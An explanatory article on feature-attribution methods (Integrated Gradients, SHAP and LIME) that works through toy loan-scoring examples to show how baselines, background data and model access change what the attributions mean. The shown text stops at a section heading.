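# Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME: what they measure, what access they need and when they can be trusted

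## What a feature attribution is and what access it needs

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that shows how much each piece of information given to a machine-learning model contributed to one output. If a bank refuses an applicant a loan because of such a model's score, the attribution might list income at −12 points, savings at −3 and length of employment at +4, where a negative number means that the fact lowered her score. She can see that income lowered it most, and if the bank has recorded her income wrongly, she knows which error to get corrected. The list describes only the model. It doesn't show that people with low incomes fail to repay or that the bank was right to use income, and she can't work out from it how large a raise would have got the loan approved.

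The three best-known methods for producing such lists are LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed Integrated Gradients.

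### A model with two features

A model, for present purposes, is a function that takes a row of facts about a case and returns a number. Each fact is a feature. The number is the prediction, which might be a credit score or a probability of default. A toy model keeps the arithmetic visible. It has two features, income and savings, both scaled to the same units, and its score is the smaller of the two:

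score = min(income, savings)

The applicant has income 1 and savings 3, so her score is 1, the smaller of the two. A lender might use this rule if it wants applicants to have both a steady income and a cushion of savings. Sundararajan and colleagues used the same function and values, without the loan example, to show that two reasonable methods can divide the credit for the score differently.

A query is one input sent to the model and the output it returns. Querying the model with the applicant's real data returns 1, which she already knew. To learn more, someone has to query it with made-up applicants, by copying her row and changing some of the features. Each changed copy is called a perturbed input. If savings drop from 3 to 2, the score stays at 1. If they drop to 0.5, the score falls to 0.5. If income rises from 1 to 2, the score rises to 2, but an income of 4 only raises it to 3, because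 savings then become the limit. So whether savings seem to matter depends on which copies someone sends.

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes by a very small amount. For this applicant, it is 1 for income and 0 for savings, so a tiny rise in income raises the score by the same amount and a tiny change in savings has no effect. With a neural network, software can compute the gradient for all features at once from the model's weights, the numbers set by training. But the gradient describes the model's behavior only near the input. The score would collapse if the applicant's savings ran out, even though the gradient for savings is 0.

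All three methods depend on how the output responds when the input changes, which people often call sensitivity. Sensitivity is also the name of an axiom, a formal requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues place on attribution methods and that Integrated Gradients satisfies. A method can be sensitive in the everyday sense and still break the axiom.

### Compared with what?

The imaginary attribution above adds up to −11 points, which is meaningless until we know what score the applicant is 11 points below. In the toy model, the total depends on whom we compare her with, even though her data and the model stay the same. She scores 1. A person with no income and no savings scores 0, so that comparison gives one point of credit to share out. Someone with 2 of each scores 2, so that comparison gives one point of blame, even though her savings are higher. A person with 1 of each scores the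 same as she does, so there is no difference to explain.

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the need for a comparison to the way people assign blame, by imagining the outcome without the thing they blame. A model usually can't accept a row with a missing value, so the feature has to be given a specific replacement value. Sarpong and Commey's survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), lists "Compared to what?" as one of five choices that determine what an attribution means. The usual answers it gives are all zeros, the population average, rows drawn from the training data, and something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of a photograph.

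The same problem arises in credit regulation. Lenders in the United States must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of that rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, lets a lender with a scoring system pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either people who only just passed or all applicants. The two comparisons can give different reasons. Suppose an applicant earns 20 points for income and 15 for savings. People who only just passed average 22 and 25, so compared with them her largest shortfall is in savings. All applicants average 30 and 20, so compared with them her largest shortfall is in income. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a further option, proposed by researchers at the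 bank Wells Fargo, which compares the applicant with the profile of an approved applicant.

Each of the three methods makes the comparison differently. Integrated Gradients uses a single reference input, called a baseline. For image recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an entirely black image. The right baseline for a loan application is much less obvious, since an applicant with zero in every field would be an odd point of comparison.

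SHAP uses background data, a set of rows from which the software draws values for features that it treats as unknown. The official SHAP tutorials commonly use 100 background rows. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large loan request. To judge what the payment history contributed, the software compares predictions that use the applicant's real payment history with predictions that use other people's. It repeats the comparison for different coalitions, which are subsets of features that keep their real values while background rows supply the rest. The resulting numbers add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction over the background data.

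Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both designed to satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the reference prediction. LIME doesn't guarantee this. It compares the applicant with a neighbourhood of similar inputs. The software generates many perturbed inputs, gives more weight to those that resemble the applicant, and fits a simple model to the original model's predictions for them. The person running LIME has to decide how large the neighbourhood is.

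### Four levels of access

So far we have assumed that the person asking can query the model on any input. The refused applicant can't, and neither can many of the people who might want to check the bank's answer.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes its terms from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can design inputs, send them and study the outputs. White-box access includes the weights and gradients, and grey-box access lies somewhere in between. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers investigations of AI systems after an incident, defines black-box access more loosely, as having only the inputs, outputs and externally visible behaviour. The difference matters for feature attribution because LIME and SHAP work by sending the model new inputs,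 which an investigator with only a file of old inputs and outputs can't do. It therefore helps to split access into four levels.

The fullest kind of access is weight access, which means having the model's parameters. Someone with the parameters can compute gradients or, if the model is made of decision trees, read its branching rules. Developers have this access, as does anyone who downloads an openly released model.

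The next level down is query access with no practical limit. A firm that builds its product on another company's hosted model often has this access, and can keep sending inputs as long as it pays for them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat such a firm as the typical grey-box investigator, with logs and settings but no weights, and consider this the most common position in practice. According to Casper and colleagues, outside auditors of the most advanced AI systems have also mostly had query access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that developers still decide whether to grant even that.

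Query access can also be limited. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, give the example of an interface that caps requests, so that an outsider could compute explanations for only a handful of cases.

The lowest level of access is a set of recorded decisions, with past inputs and their outputs but no way to request more. Credit models may well fall into this category. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies a different task, tracing predictions back to training examples, but it lists financial risk engines among the systems that often expose no interface at all. A regulator or a journalist might obtain thousands of a lender's records, while an applicant usually has only her own.

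| Access | Who typically has it | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Yes, if the model has usable gradients | Yes, with faster versions for some model types | Yes |
| Unlimited queries | Customer of a hosted service; some outside auditors | Approximately, by nudging each feature in turn | Yes, given background data | Yes |
| A few queries | Customer or auditor under a request cap | Rarely | Rough estimate | Rough estimate |
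| Recorded decisions only | Regulator or researcher with a file; affected person with one row | No | No | No |

Access to the weights doesn't help Integrated Gradients if the model is a set of decision trees, because the output moves in steps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. SHAP has a version that reads the tree structure directly. An auditor with unlimited queries but no customer data still has to find background rows somewhere. LIME can work with a service that returns only yes or no, but nudging a feature slightly and watching for a change requires a numerical score, since a yes will nearly always stay a yes.

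The bottom row is marked "no" because none of the methods can run on the lender's model without new queries. People can instead train a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the original, and explain that. But suppose, in the toy example, that everyone on file has more savings than income. A lender who scores by the smaller of the two and a lender who ignores savings would then have left identical files, and no analysis of the records could tell which lender it was. Fonseca and Stoyanovich accept this limit. Their method estimates attributions from records alone, and they describe the result as "true to the data" rather than "true to the model".

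### Faithful and stable

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model behaves. Ribeiro and colleagues require this only locally, near the input being explained, arguing that only a full description of the model could be faithful everywhere.

Even for one input, faithfulness is hard to judge until we settle what the explanation claims. For example, the statement that savings contributed to the applicant's score is false if it means that slightly different savings would have changed the score, but true if it means that she would have scored lower with no savings. Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between published tests of faithfulness comes from this kind of ambiguity, and they prove that three such tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

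An explanation is stable if it stays nearly the same when something that should not matter changes, such as the explainer's own random draws. LIME and many versions of SHAP query the model on only a random sample of the possible perturbed inputs, so two runs can differ. Hwang and colleagues show this with an applicant called Alice, whom a credit model rejects with high confidence. One run of SHAP gives her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the leading factors. A rerun on the same model and data gives three different factors: savings, checking account and credit history.

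The trained model can also vary, because developers retrain models regularly and training usually involves chance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model that uses both income and debt-to-income ratio, which tend to move together. Over 20 retrainings that differ only in their random seed, SHAP can rank income as the top driver about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. Each ranking may be perfectly faithful to its own model. The instability comes from training, so a better explainer would not remove it.

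Finally, the input or its encoding can change. For example, a lender may store the same applicant's age in years or in bands. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that sorting age into bands moved it by as many as 20 positions in the SHAP ranking.

Stability is much easier to check than faithfulness, because it only takes a second run, but it is also easier to fake. A program that attributed every refusal to income would be perfectly stable, yet wrong about every applicant whose savings were the lower figure. A milder form of this problem occurs in practice. When Hwang and colleagues condensed the background data into cluster averages, SHAP's results varied much less from run to run, but they often moved away from the results computed with the full background data. Part of the added stability came from using a different reference, which changed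 what SHAP was measuring.

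## Integrated Gradients: adding up gradients between a baseline and the input

The simplest way to explain a prediction is to compute the gradient at the input and multiply each feature's gradient by the feature's value. This works for a linear model, where the gradient is the same everywhere. It breaks down when the output levels off, which Sundararajan and colleagues show with a neural network that has only one input:

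f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The output of f therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the feature gets no credit for the output, even though it is the model's only feature. A lender would have the same problem if its score stopped rising once savings passed some ceiling. Savings would get no credit for any applicant above the ceiling, including those whose score came mostly from savings.

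Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the input. Between 0 and 2, the gradient of f is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much the output rose.

### The formula and the computation

Write x for the input, b for the baseline and f for the model. The attribution to feature i is

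$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the integral is the feature's average gradient along the straight line between them. The factor in front is the feature's own change from its baseline value. Software approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

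$$\text{IG}_i \approx (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(b+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

In practice the computation goes as follows:

1. Choose a baseline and a number of points.
2. Construct the inputs that lie at those points, which are blends of the baseline and the real input.
3. Compute the model's gradient at each one.
4. Average the gradients for each feature.
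5. Multiply each average by the difference between the feature's real value and its baseline value.

### Why the attributions add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the prediction at the point a fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum of the features' gradients, each multiplied by that feature's total change:

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

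Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(b). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the attributions, so the attributions add up to f(x) − f(b).

For the proof, Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the model is continuous everywhere and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that these conditions aren't enough. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere. They repaired the proof by also requiring that the function's steepness have an upper limit and that the gradient exist at almost every point on the path.

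Common networks meet the first condition, but the second can fail even in the toy loan model, which scores an applicant by the smaller of income and savings. If the applicant's income and savings are equal and the baseline is zero, they stay equal along the entire path, and the model has no gradient where they are equal. Near a tie, a small change in the inputs can shift all the credit from one feature to the other. With income of 1 and savings of 1.01, income gets all the credit, but if the two figures are swapped, savings gets it all.

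### The loan applicant with two baselines

The applicant from the first section has income 1 and savings 3, and scores 1. With the baseline (0, 0), someone with no income and no savings, the point a fraction α of the way along has income α and savings 3α. Income is always the smaller, so its gradient is 1 throughout and the gradient for savings is 0:

- income: (1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ 1 dα = 1
- savings: (3 − 0) × ∫₀¹ 0 dα = 0

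Now take as the baseline someone with income 2 and no savings. Along this path income is 2 − α and savings are 3α. Savings are the smaller until α = 1/2, where both equal 1.5, and income is the smaller after that. Each feature therefore has a gradient of 1 for half the path:

- income: (1 − 2) × 1/2 = −0.5
- savings: (3 − 0) × 1/2 = 1.5

Both baselines score 0, so both pairs of attributions add up to 1. But changing the baseline turns income from the only feature in her favor into one that counts against her. Each attribution is correct for its own baseline, because she has more income than someone with none and less than someone who earns 2. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the prediction. Both baselines here follow that advice, but a refusal letter based on one would contradict a letter based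 on the other.

Completeness also lets us check for numerical error by comparing the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(b). With the second baseline and only five points, the sum formula gives −0.6 for income and 1.2 for savings, which add up to 0.6 instead of 1. With 51 points, the total is about 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the approximation within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend adding points if the totals don't match.

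When a model has several classes, explaining the predicted class requires the gradient of that class's score at every point on the path, even where another class scores higher. Otherwise the gradients come from different outputs, and the attributions need not add up to the change in that class's score. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) keeps to the predicted class's score in its benchmark on tabular data, with 50 points on the path.

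Passing the test shows little beyond correct arithmetic. Both answers for the loan applicant pass it.

### The axioms and what they single out

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method mainly by axioms, because they thought that experiments couldn't separate a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. Besides completeness, the important ones are:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
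- Implementation invariance: two models that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their developers built them.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

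Integrated Gradients satisfies all of these. The plain gradient fails sensitivity, as in the example of the function that levels off. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two older methods that pass credit backward through a network's layers, fail implementation invariance.

The dummy axiom guarantees zero attribution only for inputs that don't affect the model's output, so an input containing only noise can still receive credit. In *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020) built a model with two inputs, one containing a signal plus noise and the other only the same noise. The model subtracts the second from the first to recover the signal. Integrated Gradients gives the noise input substantial credit, which they count as a failure. It is a failure if the user wants to know which input contains the signal. But the attribution is a reasonable description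 of the model, because changing the noise input would change the output.

The 2017 paper also argued that the axioms lead specifically to Integrated Gradients. Path methods add up gradients in the same way but may follow a curved route from the baseline to the input. The paper claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and that Integrated Gradients is the only one that also satisfies symmetry.

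Even as stated, the second claim covers only methods that use a single path. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that the Shapley average over feature orders, which SHAP is based on, satisfies the same axioms by averaging over many paths. With the zero baseline, this average gives each of the loan applicant's features half a point. The researchers called it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

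Later work found errors in both claims. The first claim relied on a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a project among its users, where extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks, whose outputs can go down as well as up. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative attribution if no move from the baseline toward the input lowers the output. The methods that remain are averages over paths on which each feature moves in only one direction.

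Lerma and Lucas disproved the second claim. Symmetry restricts the path only when two features start at equal values and end at equal values, so a path method can use a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. Their example is artificial, but *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) contains a proof that a practical method with curved paths satisfies symmetry. The proof looks right, because two interchangeable features with equal values also have equal gradients and so move together. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless list the method as losing symmetry because its path depends on the model's gradients.

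*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) restored uniqueness by adding an axiom called affine scale invariance. It requires attributions to stay the same when a feature changes units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that use one path on which no feature reverses direction, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. The axiom covers only shifting and rescaling. A lender that stores the logarithm of income can get different attributions from one that stores dollars, because a straight line in logarithms is a curve in dollars.

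The same paper proves uniqueness among all methods that use a baseline, but only with stronger and more debatable axioms. One of them, proportionality, requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the features, each feature gets credit in proportion to its amount. Another result concerns how credit is split when features are multiplied. For example, if the model multiplies the 100th power of one feature by a second feature, and the baseline is zero, Integrated Gradients gives the first feature 100/101 of the credit, whereas the Shapley average gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the first split fairer, but doubt that a single best method exists. Methods that satisfy the completeness and linearity axioms can still mislead users about how a model behaves.

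### Weights, queries and decision trees

*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) notes that gradients take little compute with access to the model's weights, because one forward and backward pass through the network covers every feature. An explanation that uses 50 points between the baseline and the input therefore takes 50 such passes, whether the model has ten features or a hundred thousand.

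Someone with only query access can estimate the gradient by finite differences. They query the model with one feature raised by a small amount h, query it again with that feature at h below its original value, and divide the difference between the outputs by 2h. This takes two queries per feature at each point on the path, so 10 features and 50 points take 1,000 queries. *MAFT* (2024), a method for testing models for unfairness, only raises the feature and compares the output with that at the unchanged point. All features share the unchanged point, so the total falls to 550 queries, but the error shrinks only in proportion to h. For a model that squares its input, the true gradient at 2 is 4, and this version with h = 0.001 gives 4.001.

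Estimating the gradient only at the real input would take even less computation, but *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) shows that such estimates violate sensitivity just as exact gradients do. The user therefore has to estimate gradients at points along the whole path.

A small color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 15 million queries, at two per feature for each of 50 points. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (2019) instead moves all features at once in a random direction and averages over as many directions as the user has queries for. Using fewer directions makes the estimate noisier. Rounding is a problem for all of these estimates, because if a service reports scores only to the nearest whole point, a small change to the input usually produces no visible difference, and a large change no longer measures the gradient.

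Integrated Gradients fails on decision trees even with full access to the model. Suppose a tree gives a score of 1 if income is at least 0.71 and 0 otherwise, and the path runs from income 0 to income 1. The gradient is 0 on both sides of the threshold and undefined at it, so the attributions add up to 0 although the score rose by 1. Estimating the gradient with finite differences doesn't help. With 50 points and h = 0.001, no query pair straddles the threshold, so the attribution is still 0. If the threshold were 0.70, one point would land exactly on it, and income would get an attribution of 10 although the score rose by only 1.

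*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) extends the method to such models by treating each jump as the limit of increasingly steep ramps. This requires knowing where the jumps are. For most people with a tree model, the version of SHAP made for trees is the more obvious choice.

### Choosing a baseline for images and tables

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero score isn't enough because a picture of a microscope with tiny, deliberately chosen changes can score zero for "elephant", and an explanation that used it as the baseline could pick up traces of the microscope. The black image they suggest meets both conditions, but the formula multiplies by the difference from the baseline, so a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this happens even in a photograph that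 the model recognizes as a blackbird. One fix they describe is to average the results from a black and a white baseline.

The average case is a common baseline for tabular data, and it has the same problem. An applicant with exactly average income gets an attribution of zero for income, even if a little more income would have got her the loan. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies the method to a simple simulated weather system with the average state as the baseline, and finds that all variables seem unimportant near the center of the system's range. The paper considers an explicit baseline an advantage because it makes clear what question the user is asking, but warns that the average state may never occur. The average loan applicant may likewise have 1.3 children, which no real applicant can have.

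Another option is Expected Gradients, which averages the attributions over many baselines drawn from the training data. Averaging over the two baselines used earlier would give the loan applicant 0.25 for income and 0.75 for savings. These attributions add up to her prediction minus the average baseline prediction. This avoids relying on one arbitrary person as the baseline, but it hides that income helped her in one comparison and hurt her in the other.

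### Changing the path

The points between the baseline and the input can be as unlike the training data as the baseline itself, and the model's gradients may be erratic there. *Spectral Integrated Gradients* (2026) lists eight earlier methods that replace the straight-line path. For example, Guided Integrated Gradients first changes the features with small gradients, and Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. *FRInGe* (2026) describes another method, which looks for the shortest path in a geometry derived from the model's gradients.

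Changing the path can only move credit between features, because the total depends only on the two endpoints. If the features don't interact, every path gives the same attributions. Lerma and Lucas illustrate the effect of the path with a model that multiplies two features, using paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The first feature's credit is the area under the path and the second's is the area above it, so bending the path to increase one reduces the other by the same amount.

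*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether curved paths help. Several recent methods use image generators to produce paths of more natural-looking images, with large reported improvements. Kavak and Wachinger noticed that these methods also change the baseline, usually from black to a noise image. They tested the effects of the path and the baseline separately on three image collections and two classifiers, using nine measures of quality.

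When they replaced the paths from one generator with straight lines between the same endpoints, the straight lines did significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. With a second generator, the straight lines did better in 10 and worse in 13, with no clear difference in the other 25. The baseline mattered more than the path. A straight line from a single random noise image beat one from the black baseline on the average of all nine measures, using the same number of gradients. Averaging over 16 noise images ranked first among 15 methods on seven of the nine measures.

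This is fairly strong evidence against using an image generator, but weaker evidence that noise is the right baseline. Five of the measures replace pixels with the average training color, which is probably closer to the average of the noise images than to black, so they may favor the noise baseline. The improvement also appears on the other four, which measure whether the attributions land on the object and whether they change with the class. The study didn't test methods that find curved paths inside a compressed representation of the image, and its results may not apply to tabular data.

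*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight line and averages over baselines placed along it. The average reduces to a single weighted integral, so it needs no extra path for each baseline. However, the attributions no longer add up to the difference from the original baseline. For the loan applicant and a zero baseline, sampling baselines evenly along the line gives a total of 0.5 instead of 1.

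A value halfway between two genetic variants has no meaning, so *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) routes the path through the records of people in the dataset. The paper also notes that rounding each value to a valid one isn't enough, because nobody may have the resulting combination. Loan tables also have fields where halfway values have no meaning, such as home ownership and number of children.

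### Text

Language models convert each token (a word or word fragment) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated Gradients can blend embeddings, but a blend of two words' embeddings usually doesn't correspond to any word. Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-zero embedding as the baseline. They conceded that it isn't a valid input, but found that it worked because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

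That seems to hold up poorly in current large language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that gradients near the zero end of the path are unreliable but large enough to dominate the sum. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) replaces the straight line with a path chosen to suit discrete words and uses the mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word, as the baseline.

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) includes a variant that explains one word at a time, using a baseline that masks only that word. By completeness, the word's total attribution equals the prediction with the word minus the prediction with it masked, which can be computed with two model queries and no gradients.

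A mask makes most sense as a baseline if the model has learned what it means. Diffusion language models learn to fill in masked tokens throughout a text, so *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats the mask as a learned representation of missing information. Models that write one token after another, as most chatbots do, have no equivalent. Even a diffusion model was trained only on the ends of the path, never on half-masked tokens. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks the whole prompt and uses the model's resulting internal state as the baseline. The tokens' attributions add up exactly to the effect of inserting the prompt.

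All of these methods except the two-query shortcut need access to the model's internals. A hosted language model normally accepts only whole tokens, so a customer can't send it the blends along the path to estimate gradients by finite differences.

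## SHAP: averaging over which features are known

Integrated Gradients moves all the features from their baseline values to their real values together. SHAP switches them one at a time and credits each feature with the resulting change in the prediction. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. It doesn't need gradients, so it also works for decision trees and for models that people can only query.

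### The Shapley value

The averaging rule comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who earn something together might divide it. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in which people join the group one at a time. Each is paid the amount by which their arrival raises what the group can earn, averaged over all possible orders. Suppose three people own one glove each, two right gloves and one left, and a pair sells for $6. The owner of the left glove completes a pair if she arrives second or third, which happens in two thirds of the orders, so she gets $4. The other two get $1 each.

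In general, let N be the set of n players and let v(S) be the payoff that a coalition S can earn without the others. Player i's Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what player i adds to the coalition S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S arrive before player i.

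*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) lists four properties that only this formula satisfies together. One is efficiency, meaning the payments add up to the total payoff. The others are the symmetry, dummy and linearity axioms that Integrated Gradients also satisfies, applied to players and payoffs instead of features and predictions.

### From players to features

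Lundberg and Lee turned this into an explanation by treating the features as the players. The payoff of a coalition is the expected prediction when only the features in that coalition are known. In the simplest version, the software fills in the unknown features from each of K background rows in turn and averages the model's predictions:

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S,\;z^{(k)}_{N\setminus S}\big)$$

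Here x is the applicant's row and z⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th background row. The payoff is the average prediction over the background data when no features are known, and the applicant's prediction when all of them are known. By efficiency, the SHAP values therefore sum to the difference between these two predictions, which is the completeness property.

Lundberg and Lee justified the method with a slightly different list of properties. The most important addition is consistency, which means that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before.

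These theorems prove less than people often assume, because they fix how to divide a payoff but not which payoff to divide. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, point out that researchers have chosen the payoff in many ways, with very different results, and that each result is the unique Shapley value of its own game. The properties are also guaranteed only for the game, and may fail for the model. Suppose a lender's model adds income and savings, and an applicant has 2 of each. If the background averages are 1.8 for income and 1.1 for savings, SHAP gives income 0.2 and savings 0.9, because in a linear model each feature gets its weight times its distance from the average. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a failure of symmetry, since the model treats the two features alike. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification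 in explainable AI*, disagree, arguing that the value further from its average does more to explain an unusual prediction. Their reading seems right for a method meant to explain a difference from the average.

### The loan applicant's four coalitions

The applicant from the earlier sections has income 1 and savings 3, and the lender's score is the smaller of the two. Two features make four coalitions. The table gives each coalition's payoff for three backgrounds: a person with no income or savings, a person with no income and savings of 3, and both people together.

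| Known features | Background (0, 0) | Background (0, 3) | Both rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | min(0, 0) = 0 | min(0, 3) = 0 | 0 |
| Income | min(1, 0) = 0 | min(1, 3) = 1 | 0.5 |
| Savings | min(0, 3) = 0 | min(0, 3) = 0 | 0 |
| Income and savings | min(1, 3) = 1 | min(1, 3) = 1 | 1 |

There are only two orders, so each feature's SHAP value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. With the background (0, 0):

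- income: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5
- savings: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5

Neither feature raises the score alone, and whichever comes second gets the whole point. With the background (0, 3):

- income: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 1
- savings: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

Savings get nothing because the applicant has exactly as much as the person in the background. With both rows:

- income: ½ × (0.5 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.75
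- savings: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

The last pair is the average of the other two. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that this always happens when the software fills in unknown features from background rows. Averaging the rows first and then explaining is a different calculation, and it is a safe shortcut only for linear models. Here, the average of the two background people has no income and savings of 1.5, and using that one row gives attributions of 1 for income and 0 for savings.

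### Choosing the background means choosing the question

The share of the credit that went to savings ranged from zero to half depending on the background, even though the applicant, the model and the score stayed the same and all three backgrounds have an average score of 0. The applicant needed both her income and her savings to score 1 when compared with someone who has nothing, but only her income made a difference when she was compared with someone who has the same savings.

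Hwang and colleagues therefore treat the background distribution as part of the quantity that SHAP estimates. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) shows how the choice of background can be useful, using a model that predicts the risk of death. With a background of older men, the SHAP values for an older man explain why his risk differs from that of his peers, whereas a background of the whole population would give his age and sex much of the credit. But a lender could also pick a background that makes the attribution to an awkward feature disappear, as happened with savings above, and completeness would still hold.

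Once someone has chosen a population, the number of rows sampled from it affects how accurate the estimates are. The SHAP software's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows for tree models. The mean squared error is typically inversely proportional to the number of rows, so using four times as many rows halves the typical error.

### Two meanings of "unknown"

The method described so far fills in unknown features with values from a background row, ignoring the known features. Researchers call this marginal or interventional SHAP. The alternative, conditional or observational SHAP, uses only values that are plausible given the known features. If a model uses age and years of employment, and the applicant is 22, the marginal version will sometimes query the model about a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment. The conditional version would only consider work histories a 22-year-old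 could have.

The two versions agree when the features are independent, which they rarely are in lending data. An example from Janzing and colleagues, with loan labels added, shows how they differ. Suppose a lender's score equals the applicant's income and ignores savings. Half the people on file have income 0 and savings 0, and the other half have income 1 and savings 1. The applicant has income 1 and savings 1, so she scores 1, 0.5 above the average.

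With independent replacement, the expected score is 1 when only her income is known. It stays at 0.5 when only her savings are known, because the software still draws income from everyone on file. Income therefore gets a SHAP value of 0.5 and savings get 0. To compute these values, the software had to query the model about nonexistent people who have income but no savings, or savings but no income.

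With conditioning, knowing her savings is as good as knowing her income, because everyone with savings of 1 also has income of 1. Whichever feature becomes known first raises the expected score to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature therefore gets 0.25, although the model never uses savings.

Independent replacement normally takes all the unknown features from the same background row, which preserves the relationships among them. Another variant draws each unknown feature separately from its own column, which produces even less realistic people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports that analysts nevertheless rated this variant the clearest of those they saw.

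### True to the model or true to the data

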